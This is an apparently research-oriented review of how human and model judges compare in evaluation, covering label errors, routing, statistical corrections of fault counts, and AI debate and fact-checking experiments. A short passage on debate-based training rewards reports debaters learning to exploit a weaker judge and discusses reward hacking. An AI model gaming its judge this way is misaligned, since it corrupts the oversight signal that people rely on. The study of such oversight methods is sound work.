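Repeated sampling removes most of the randomness in a model's answers but none of its consistent errors, so a vote over 50 samples from one model, like the one in Jain and colleagues' study, is very different from a vote among 50 raters. Even retraining a model adds little independence. When Hossain and colleagues trained the same model twice from different random seeds, adding the second version to a panel raised the effective number of votes by only 0.11.

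Comparing the model's 50-sample vote with a single human rating is unfair because voting averages out most of the model's random errors, while the single rating still contains those that a vote among people would remove. The model led individual raters by 12.6 points but led their majority vote by only 7.1. It would be fair to compare one model answer with one rating, or a model vote with a human vote.

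### Ties and "can't tell"

An even number of votes can tie, and the rule for ties can change the result. Hossain and colleagues count ties as errors. Their panel of ten weaker models tied on 13% of pairs in one test and scored 60.3%, below its members' average of 63%. Breaking ties by coin flip would have raised the panel's score to about 67%, above that average. Jain and colleagues mark a tied sentence "Inaccurate", which makes the human panel more likely to flag sentences, as a lower threshold would.

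"Can't tell" answers give experimenters even more choice in scoring. Suppose a rater answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 68 right, and says "can't tell" to the other 20. The score is 68% if those 20 count as errors, 78% if they earn half credit, as coin flips would on average, and 85% if the experimenter drops them. A model that must answer every question and scores 76% beats the rater under the first rule but loses under the other two. Researchers should at least report the share of unanswered items and apply the same rule to both sides. In a hybrid, "can't tell" is useful because it shows which items to hand to another judge.

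### The ceiling set by faulty labels

If 10% of the gold labels in a set of two-answer questions are wrong, a perfect judge disagrees with all of those labels and scores 90%. A judge who is wrong on 8% of items, all of them mislabeled, scores 98%, eight points higher than the perfect judge, because with only two possible answers each error matches the wrong label. A label error rate of 10% is realistic, because Shi and colleagues were deliberately looking for reliable datasets and required at least 90% of the labels to be correct.

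The damage is milder when a judge's errors have nothing to do with the label errors. If a share e of labels is wrong, a judge with true accuracy a then scores

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

so at e = 10% every true difference between judges shrinks by a fifth, but their order stays the same. The order reverses when one judge shares more of the label-makers' mistakes. Labels from crowd workers can therefore hide a superior model, or a specialist who knows more than the crowd, while labels made with the help of models can hide a superior person. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2, a test set for judges, because GPT-4o and Claude had helped to set some of its labels and models from the same families were on the panel.

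Wrong labels can also make judges appear to share errors. Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong and that three judges each err independently on 3% of items. Each would score 92.3%, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.59, because all three would usually disagree with the same wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues measured similar values for their three leading models on RewardBench 2, with accuracies of 91% to 93% and a correlation of 0.56. They found that flipping labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the panel of ten weaker models, whose real errors far outnumber any label errors. Some of the overlap between the leading models may therefore come from wrong labels.

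#### Blind adjudication

The usual remedy is to send the items on which the judge and the label disagree to an expert, who decides without knowing which answer is the judge's. This works for the perfect judge, whose score rises from 90% to 100% because the expert agrees with it on every disputed item.

Reviewing only a judge's own disagreements with the labels inflates the score of the judge who is wrong on 8% of items. That judge disagrees with the labels on only 2% of items and is right on all of them, so the judge also scores 100% once the expert has corrected those labels. The review cannot expose errors that the judge shares with the labels. Researchers should instead review every item on which any judge disagrees with the label, and apply the corrected labels to all judges. The two judges here would then get their true scores, 100% and 92%. Checking a random sample of the items on which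 all judges agree with the label would help to find errors they all share.

Adjudication also assumes that there is a right answer. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and the models disagreed among themselves mostly over texts that also divided people. When the researchers clarified a vague set of coding rules, agreement rose. A mismatch with a human label can mean that the model is wrong, that the label is wrong, or that the text has two defensible readings. The researchers propose reporting bounds on a result instead of a single figure calculated as if each text had one true label. But they use disagreement between models to find the ambiguous texts,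 so the bounds do not cover mistakes that all the models share.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

Suppose that a person and a model judge the same 1,000 items separately:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 550 | 120 |
| Human wrong | 180 | 150 |

Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of items on which only the human is right, here 12%. The risk is the share on which only the model is right, here 18%, because handing those items to the human would replace a right verdict with a wrong one. An oracle router, which picks a right verdict whenever either judge gives one, would score 85%.

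Let b be the share of items that both judges get right. Then:

human accuracy = b + opportunity

model accuracy = b + risk

oracle accuracy = b + opportunity + risk

The oracle therefore scores higher than the model by the opportunity and higher than the human by the risk. Its gain over the better single judge is the smaller of these two, here 12 points over the model's 73%.

A real router's net gain in correct verdicts is the number of model errors it corrects minus the number of correct model verdicts it overrides. If it sends the person 60 of the 120 opportunity items and 60 of the 180 risk items, the net gain is zero.

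The oracle gain is also a poor guide to how much a second judge knows. On two-way questions, a coin flip would be right on half of this model's 270 errors. That is an opportunity of 13.5%, which is more than the person offers, but nobody could exploit it without knowing in advance when the coin would be right. Part of any human opportunity is luck of this kind, which may help explain why Shi and colleagues measured an oracle gain above ten points while their routers captured almost none of it on average.

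### Picking a threshold and scoring it on the same items

Trying every cutoff for confidence routing and keeping the best tends to overstate the gain when the same items are used to score it. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 400 of 2,000 two-way items, and each is equally likely to be right at every level of model confidence. Routing is then worthless, but its net gain still varies by chance as the cutoff rises. At the best cutoff, the gain averages about 15 items, so routing appears to add almost 0.8 percentage points. On new items, the same cutoff would add nothing on average. Jain and colleagues chose and scored their 0.62 cutoff on the same sentences, so luck may account for part of its gain.

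The fix is to choose the cutoff on one set of items and score it, unchanged, on a separate set. Shi and colleagues did this for their cutoffs and their rescaling curves. They also kept items with shared content in the same set, since near-copies across sets would let a chance fit to the first set raise the score on the second. They held out two whole datasets to test whether the routers worked on unfamiliar tasks. When labels are scarce, researchers can divide the items into five parts, choose a cutoff on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring.

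The same problem affects any choice based on scores. Kohli used the same items to identify the best of nine models and to compare that model with the panel, which makes the model look slightly better than it is.

### Correcting a model's count of faults

Developers often want to know what share of a system's answers is faulty, and a model can judge far more answers than people can. The company's model from the previous section catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 20% of sound answers. If 5% of answers are faulty, it flags 23.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, runs this calculation backward:

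estimated fault rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This gives (23.5% − 20%) ÷ 70%, or 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the flagged share and the two error rates, which researchers have to estimate from human-labelled answers. The interval is needed because a small change in an estimated error rate can greatly change the result. If the company had estimated the false positive rate at 22% instead of 20%, the corrected fault rate would have been 2.2%. The formula also requires the judge to be better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, and the closer the judge is to guessing, the more the division magnifies small errors in the estimates.

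Prediction-powered inference is simpler. It measures how much the model overcounts or undercounts faults in a small labeled sample, then corrects the model's overall rate by that amount. Suppose that people label 400 random answers and find 21 faults, while the model flags 95 of the 400. The model overcounts by 74 in 400, or 18.5 points. Subtracting this from the model's 23.5% flag rate on the full set again gives a fault rate of 5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen one, provided that the labeled answers are a random subset of the whole.

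That condition is easy to break. If the company reused an old labeled set in which half the answers were faulty, the model would flag 55% of the answers in that set, an overcount of only 5 points, and the "corrected" fault rate would be 18.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. A company should use prediction-powered inference if it can label a fresh random sample, but Rogan–Gladen is safer if it must reuse old labels.

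Sometimes it is better to ignore the model and average the human labels. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, for a judge equally accurate on faulty and sound answers, the Rogan–Gladen correction beats the human average only if that accuracy exceeds about 85% when half the answers are faulty, and about 96% when 5% are. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, met the condition. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, PPI++, mostly avoids the problem by giving a poor judge little weight.

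Comparing two systems adds the assumption that the judge is equally good at checking both. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Youden's J, the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at three times the true size. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between them.

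All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so mistakes in the labels pass straight into the corrected figure.

### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Other recent methods test whether a model could replace a human rater when no gold labels exist. The test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) starts with at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. A tie counts as a success for both. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

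The test defines "beats" generously. Because people cost more, it subtracts a margin from the person's success rate (10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained raters and 20 for experts). A model can therefore pass against experts with a somewhat lower success rate than theirs. Using the model may still be a sensible way to save money, but passing the test is not evidence that it judges as well as an expert.

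*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people rate every item, which crowd work seldom meets. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement within the mixed panel to agreement among the people. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is clearly less than 10%. If human agreement is 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement in the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. About 100 items were often enough for the test. It is unsafe where people hardly agree, because the allowed increase grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model answering at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

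Both tests reward a model for resembling the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets the best possible score in their test by reproducing the raters' majority vote, so a model scores lower for being right where most raters are wrong. Identifying such a model requires correct answers that don't come from the raters. Omar and colleagues had these for a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people rarely make the same mistakes when recognizing a frog or a truck, so the result is weak evidence about subjects on which they do.

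## Debate experiments with human and model judges

A judge's score after a debate depends partly on what the judge already knew. A model that has read thousands of papers on a subject can outscore a person without following the arguments any better. To account for this, some researchers have hidden the relevant information from every judge, and others have recorded each judge's verdict before and after the debate. They disagree about whether people or models judge debates better, partly because they used these different methods.

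### Questions about a story the judge has not read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science fiction stories they were unlikely to know. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, read the story. One argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, and a tool confirmed which of their quotations were real. After three rounds, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4-Turbo judging without the story.

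Without a debate, when judges saw only the question and the two answers, people scored 60% and GPT-4-Turbo scored 48%, which is about what guessing would give. Both therefore gained 28 points from debate, and the human lead was 12 points with or without it.

People and GPT-4-Turbo gained equally from the debates in percentage points, but people gained more when measured by the odds of a right verdict, meaning right verdicts per wrong one. The odds rose from 1.5 to 7.3 for people, a factor of 4.9, and from 0.92 to 3.2 for GPT-4-Turbo, a factor of 3.4. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use and which takes the natural logarithm of the odds, people gained 1.59 and the model 1.23.

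The final scores are comparable because people and GPT-4-Turbo judged debates about the same 47 questions. The human baseline is less secure because it comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, since people who have judged a debate about a story can't forget it and answer unaided. A baseline from 24 questions could well be off by eight points in either direction. If people would have scored 68% unaided on the original 47, their odds of answering correctly rose by a factor of only 3.5, about the same as the model's, but if they would have scored 52%, the factor was 6.8.

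Even the final scores are imprecise, because the model's 76% comes from 47 questions and has a standard error of about six points. Khan and colleagues also tested model judges on 400 questions, where taking a majority vote over several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy by 4 points and removed 19% of the errors. Those two figures imply that a single verdict was right about 79% of the time.

#### How the two judges prepared

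The human judges had much more preparation than the model. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, an annotation platform that vetted them for reasoning skills. The recruits trained for a week on 24 easier questions, seeing the right answer after each verdict, and then judged 24 harder ones without feedback. The researchers removed the quarter who agreed least with the other recruits, and anyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. The remaining 21 people each gave about 112 more verdicts before the main test.

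The researchers chose not to select judges on accuracy because they wanted a method that would work where nobody has an answer key. When they checked afterward, though, ranking the recruits by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The filter had removed weak judges anyway, so the 88% comes from a selected and practiced group.

GPT-4-Turbo had careful instructions but no worked examples. In a separate test, showing it a few past debates with their correct answers raised its accuracy by about 6 points, half of the gap between it and the human judges. Voting would have closed about a third of the gap, but it also helps people. Human accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98% when the researchers pooled several people's verdicts on a question and weighted them by confidence.

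The experiment's method of selecting arguments favored GPT-4-Turbo over the human judges. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 candidate arguments, and GPT-4-Turbo selected the one most likely to persuade a judge. GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate as a judge when a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments. The human judges still did better than GPT-4-Turbo, even though they were reading arguments picked to suit it.

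The human lead was largest in consultancy, where people scored 78% and GPT-4-Turbo 54%. The 12-point head start explains only half of that 24-point gap. A debate opponent can point out a passage the other side left out, but a judge in consultancy has to suspect the omission and ask about it. People may therefore have been better mainly at resisting a one-sided case, which would matter a good deal for ordinary use of AI, where there is usually no opponent.

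Judges can also choose wrongly because a debater presented poor evidence, and even a better judge could not recover evidence that nobody quoted. Khan and colleagues read every transcript on which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 67% of the debates among these transcripts, the debater with the right answer had used poor quotations, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. Some errors had both causes.

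GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, so the human judges' lead over it is weak evidence about how humans compare with current models. The experiment's design is still worth knowing because neither kind of judge could have known the answers.

### Personas and controversial claims

On many important questions, judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. After debates between two copies of GPT-4o, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o as judge was right 69.8% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy as judge rose to 78.5% when the prompt gave it a persona, consisting of the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants. Rahman and colleagues take this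 result as a sign that persona judges could supervise frontier models.

The large benefit from personas is surprising, because they contain no medical knowledge and about half came from people with skeptical views. In the 78.5% condition, the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it, whereas debaters facing human judges knew nothing about the judges. This made little difference, because persona judges still scored 77.3% when the debaters did not know the persona.

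The instructions may have mattered more than the persona. In the consultancy half of the study, the persona judge's prompt included a rule that evidence counts as verified only if it comes with a source address, while the default judge's prompt had no such rule. A similar difference in the debate prompts could have raised accuracy even if the persona had no effect. An easy test would be to give the default judge all of the persona judge's instructions except the persona.

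#### Who the 70.1% describes

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people, shortlisted 158 and kept 68. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. All 68 judged consultancies. The researchers kept 51 of these judges for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

Recruiting so many skeptics barely lowered the human score, so it explains little of why people scored below the persona judges. After debates, people with mainstream views were right 71.1% of the time and skeptics 69.0%. An all-mainstream panel would have scored one percentage point higher. Keeping the more engaged judges for the debates probably raised the human score. The survey screened out people with mixed views, who might have done better or worse than either group.

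The researchers also used GPT-4o to screen the claims before reviewing them by hand, to match claims to participants and to expand search results into source material for the debaters. The screening, which had to keep claims whose false versions would convince a non-expert, could have biased the comparison in either direction. The test was unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge if the model kept claims that it tended to misjudge, and unusually easy if it chose good claims partly by using knowledge of the answers. The researchers should have screened the claims with a model that was not part of the comparison. GPT-4o's use as both debater and judge is less worrying, because it argued both sides and any bias toward its own style would not have favored one of them.

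The three scores are hard to interpret mainly because they were all measured after the debates. People also gave a verdict before each debate and were right 63.2% of the time, so the debates raised their accuracy by 6.9 points. The headline comparison includes no pre-debate score for GPT-4o, which was probably trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19. Its scores may therefore reflect prior knowledge, skill at weighing arguments or both.

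#### Personas as substitutes for people

A good substitute for a person would get the same items right and make the same mistakes, so a persona judge that scores 78.5% is a poor substitute for people who score 70.1%.

Rahman and colleagues also measured agreement directly, by giving GPT-4o the cases that people had judged. In debates, it gave the same verdict as the person 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Some of this agreement arises because both judges are often right. If errors were independent, people with 70.1% accuracy would agree with the default model (69.8% accurate) on 58% of true-or-false items and with the persona model (78.5% accurate) on 61%. Agreement was therefore about 10 points higher than expected for the default model and about 5 points higher for the persona model. The estimate is rough, since the accuracy and agreement figures may come from different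 runs, but it suggests that the persona made GPT-4o's verdicts less like those of the person it was imitating.

In consultancy, personas did raise agreement, from 52.2% to 64.7%. They may be better at capturing how readily someone goes along with a single adviser than how someone weighs two. A developer who uses personas to predict how people will react to a debate should first check them against real people in the same kind of debate. Realism may not matter to a developer who only wants accurate verdicts.

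The NeurIPS conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change, which only models had judged in the earlier version. It reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4–10%, compared with 10% for COVID-19 alone in the earlier version, so debate seems to have helped less on climate. The scores of 78.5%, 70.1% and 69.8% are unchanged. The base rate also matters when comparing judges on climate claims, because the earlier version's climate set had 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge that called every claim true would have scored 80%.

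### Final accuracy or gain

Carro and colleagues recorded verdicts from human and model judges before and after debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments. The model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, did far better than the people in the final verdicts because they had already done far better before the debates.

The table lists their scores alongside those from the other two experiments. The fifth column shows the net fall in errors as a share of the judge's errors before the debate.

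| Judge | Before | After | Points gained | Initial errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 28 | 70% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 76% | 28 | 54% | 3.4 |
| People, Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 7 | 19% | 1.4 |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16 | 28% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | 84.9% | 90.4% | 6 | 37% | 1.7 |
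| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6 | None (errors grew by 43%) | 0.65 |

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people did better than GPT-5.2 on both odds and points gained. GPT-5.2 removed a larger share of its initial errors, but a few verdicts can change that share a lot when a judge starts with few errors. The percentages imply that GPT-5.2 gave 198 verdicts and went from 30 errors to 19. With three fewer net corrections, it would have removed 27% of its errors, slightly less than people did. Gemini 3 Flash removed 43% by going from 14 errors to 8, a change that could be due to chance.

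The measure also treats every initial error as equally easy to correct, but a strong judge's errors are probably the hardest to correct, and some may not be errors at all. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have domain experts verify them. If a label is wrong, a judge's correct answer counts as an error, and an honest debate can't fix it.

#### The human groups started at different levels

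The human gain is also harder to interpret because the two groups started at different levels of accuracy. People who read debates started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. People assigned to consultancy started at 51.3% and finished at 48.8%. With 92 people in the first group and 80 in the second, the ten-point gap at the start could easily be due to chance.

But a group that scores low by bad luck will tend to score higher when asked again, even if it has learned nothing, an effect known as regression to the mean. If the 92 people had been guessing both times, their score would on average have risen from 41.3% to 50%, or almost nine points. Most were probably not guessing, since many held a false belief about the general topic, so this is an upper limit on the effect, not an estimate. Still, the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups differ by only nine points,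 and with groups this size that difference could also be chance.

In two other groups from the same experiment, people read a debate alone and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups combined, it rose from about 48.5% to 58.6%. People probably learned from the debates, but a gain of 10 points is a better estimate than 16. In the combined data, errors fell by 20% and the odds of a correct verdict rose by a factor of 1.5, which puts GPT-5.2 ahead on both measures.

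Another test in the study measured whether people had learned something general. After a debate on one question, a separate group answered a different question about the same topic. They scored 58.4%, close to the 57.6% of the group tested on the question debated. Neither this result nor the small rise from their starting score of 50.6% was statistically significant. Such a test could help compare people with models, because a judge can't pass it by repeating the winning debater's conclusion.

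### Instructed beliefs and held beliefs

Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold certain beliefs, which brought the models' average score before the debate to just over 50%, closer to the people's starting score. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points, about as much as the pooled human groups. GPT-4o gained 7.1 points and GPT-5.2 only 1.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5.

These figures may not be a fair comparison, because there is good reason to doubt that an instructed belief behaves like one a person really holds. GPT-5.2 answered 84.9% of the questions correctly without an assigned belief. When instructed to hold a false belief, it gave the right answer 16.7% of the time before the debate and 5.6% after it. It still had the knowledge, whereas someone who sincerely believes that supersonic airliners never existed does not know the correct answer. The prompt told models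 to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as conflicting. The scores may therefore measure how long a model stays in its role.

Sincere beliefs also vary in strength. In the COVID-19 debates, people who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one 62% of the time if their confidence was under 40%, but only 33% of the time if it was at least 70%. The study has too few such cases to estimate these rates precisely. A prompt that gives every copy of a model the same belief in the same words does not reproduce this variation in confidence.

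Carro and colleagues tried deeper interventions on three small open models, including one that changes a model's internal activity to push it toward a persona. The strongest combination of methods made the models answer in line with the intended belief 79% of the time. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy in any of these models, with or without an instilled belief.

Instructed models are still useful for testing whether an argument will override a model's instructions, which a developer may want to know before giving a judge a long system prompt. Questions about things the model has never learned, such as private documents or events after its training data ends, would be better for comparing its judging ability with people's.

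### Models as stand-ins for human judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use weaker models in their place. Carro and colleagues analyzed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Kenton and colleagues used only model judges in their 2024 study of weak models judging strong ones. They found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little better than having the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or the same model as them.

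This pattern may or may not hold for people. In the science fiction experiment, people and models both ranked debate above consultancy, but different things persuaded them. Model judges had rated one Claude 2.1 debater far above a GPT-3.5 debater, while human judges were almost equally accurate with either.

Human and model judges differ more sharply in the later results. After debates on the same kind of material, people improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, starting above the people and finishing below them. A researcher who had used Gemma as a stand-in for people would have concluded that debate harms overseers.

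Model judges may have trouble with debates partly because they lack practice. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging debates is unfamiliar to models that developers have tuned to answer questions directly. Khan and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since training GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 debates labeled with the correct answer brought it level with Claude 2.1. But a specially trained judge can no longer stand in for an ordinary person. A study that needs a stand-in should test a smaller number of people on the same debates and report how well the model predicted their verdicts.

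The choice of task matters too. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic problems only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A programmer and a non-programmer could therefore respond very differently to the same debates about code, so "human judges" is too broad a category for such an experiment.

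#### Judges as a source of rewards

Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026 on using debate to generate training rewards. Wells and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge and raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking (earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the judge) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

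Khan and colleagues simulated mild training pressure by having a model choose the most persuasive of several arguments for the debaters to use. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates more accurately when the debaters became more persuasive, but it became less accurate when consultants did. The experiment did not test the equivalent for people, in which a person would choose the arguments. In the other two experiments, the debaters facing people did not train against them either. People in all three experiments therefore judged debaters that had no chance to learn what fools people, so their accuracy may overstate how well they would do if their judgments were used as training rewards.

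### Separating knowledge from judging ability

Two rates describe what a debate does to a judge's verdicts. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong verdicts that become right, and the spoiling rate is the share of initially right verdicts that become wrong. Then:

accuracy after = accuracy before × (1 − spoiling rate) + (1 − accuracy before) × correction rate

In Rahman and colleagues' debates, people with mainstream views were right 64.2% of the time at first and 71.1% of the time afterward. The published figures imply that they corrected 43% of their initially wrong answers and changed 13% of their initially right answers to wrong ones.

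A judge with exactly these rates would gain accuracy from debates only if it started below about 76%. Above that point, debates would on average turn more right verdicts wrong than wrong verdicts right. If the judge started at Claude Sonnet 4's 85.3%, it would fall to about 80%, close to Claude's actual 78.9%, so Claude's decline doesn't show that it judges debates worse than people do. If it started at GPT-5.2's 84.9%, it would also fall to about 80%, whereas GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4%. If it started at Gemma's 72.3%, it would rise to about 75%, whereas Gemma fell to 47.5%. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.2 handled debates better than the people did, Claude about equally well and Gemma much worse.

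This calculation is rough because it applies rates from COVID-19 claims and GPT-4o debaters to other topics and a stronger debater. It also assumes that the rates stay the same when a judge knows more. A person who was right 85% of the time would probably have better reasons for those answers and abandon fewer of those answers, so the calculation may be unfair to people. A proper comparison would calculate both rates for people and models on the same debates. Carro and colleagues recorded the verdicts needed for this and have published their data.

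Even then, prior knowledge would affect the two rates. A model that picked the wrong answer may still know facts that help it recognize the right one, while a person may be new to the subject. Comparing people and models only on items where both started out wrong, with similar confidence, would reduce the model's advantage but not remove it.

The hidden-story design removes more of it. Someone could repeat the experiment with a current model as judge, using stories written after the model's training data ends. The human and model judges should read identical debates and get the same number of practice examples with answers. Half of the people could answer each question without a debate while the other half judged the debate, swapping roles from story to story. This would provide a human baseline without debate on the same questions, which the original experiment lacked.

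## Fact-checking experiments

Judges who check facts can look things up, so prior knowledge matters less than it does in a debate. Experimenters still have to decide who the human judges are, how long they may search, and how to find claims whose answers weren't in the model's training data. In the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, the human score ranged from 75.1% to 85.8% on the same 1,918 sentences and against the same model, depending on when the researchers measured it and whether they pooled the ratings.

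### A trained model against untrained raters

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact verification labeled each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

Jain and colleagues also trained the model for the task, by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on demonstrations written by skilled raters from another pool. In each demonstration, the rater split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict. The model then produced 50 outputs for each sentence, of which an average of 33 had the right format and counted toward its majority vote. Its confidence was the share of these outputs that agreed with the majority, so if 30 of 33 rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 91%.

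The human judges came from Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The judges took a short tutorial, had to pass a quiz, and worked in one-hour sessions. Any lead the model has in this study is therefore over briefly instructed members of the public, not over the trained raters, whose judgments were used as the standard.

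Part of the model's lead over the recruits may come from having learned the study's standard of accuracy from worked demonstrations, while the recruits had only their instructions. The study counts a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, and an opinion as accurate if it is reasonable and widely held. Someone who demands positive proof will therefore reject many sentences that the study counts as accurate.

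The answer scale put people at a further disadvantage. The model's overall verdicts were always "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", but a person who found no evidence either way could honestly choose "Unsupported", and got no credit if the gold label was "Accurate". Together with the rule for tied votes, this makes the human judges look more distrustful of the sentences than they may have been. The size of this effect depends on the share of sentences that were inaccurate, which the researchers don't report. Without that share, we also can't tell how well a judge would score by accepting every sentence.

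The rule that counts "Can't confidently assess" as an error would change the ranking of some models. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated. GPT-4o scored 73.3% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 62.7%, but GPT-4o declined to classify 43% of the claims and Llama only 10%. GPT-4o's score must exclude the claims it declined, since it could not otherwise exceed 57%. If declining counted as an error, GPT-4o would score about 42% and Llama about 56%.

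### A lead of 13 points or 2

The model of Jain and colleagues was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Its lead depends on which human score it is set against:

| Unaided human judges | Accuracy | Model's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, first wave | 75.1% | 12.6 |
| Majority vote, first wave (main text) | 80.6% | 7.1 |
| Majority vote, first wave (appendix) | 84.7% | 3.0 |
| One rater, later wave | 82.7% | 5.0 |
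| Majority vote, later wave | 85.8% | 1.9 |

The paper gives two figures for the first majority vote, about 79 sentences apart, and does not explain the difference. A different rule for ties could account for it. If the higher figure is right, the majority vote barely improved between the waves, though the later vote also pooled fewer ratings (3.6 per sentence, compared with about 5.5).

Individual raters improved by 7.6 points. Jain and colleagues credit practice, but people also slowed down, from 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave to an average of 13.0 across the conditions of the later wave. The time per sentence rose from 2.4 minutes to 4.6, and checking for nearly twice as long could raise accuracy without any gain in skill. People who return to a study may also be more able or motivated than those who drop out.

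Even the slowdown is hard to establish, because the average of 13.0 includes groups who also had the model's research to read. The paper doesn't report a separate speed for the unassisted group, whose accuracy is the figure in question. An experimenter could separate the effect of practice from the effect of time by giving new and experienced raters the same sentences and the same number of minutes.

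An organization deciding whom to employ may not care which explanation is right. If it has a standing team that takes four or five minutes per sentence, the later wave is the better guide, and the model's lead over a majority vote is about 36 sentences in 1,918. If it hires new people for an hour at a time, the first wave is more relevant. A single rater from the later wave, working at that wave's average speed, would beat the main text's figure for the first wave's majority vote with about a third of the labor.

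The model's score is also dated, since Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old and a current model would probably do better on the same sentences. The more lasting result is how the human score changed with practice, time and pooling.

### Handing over the doubtful sentences

The model's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of them, compared with 71.3% for the first wave's majority vote. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the model's on the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 sentences. Routing the 280 sentences to people helped because the model's accuracy fell more than people's did on the sentences where it was unsure.

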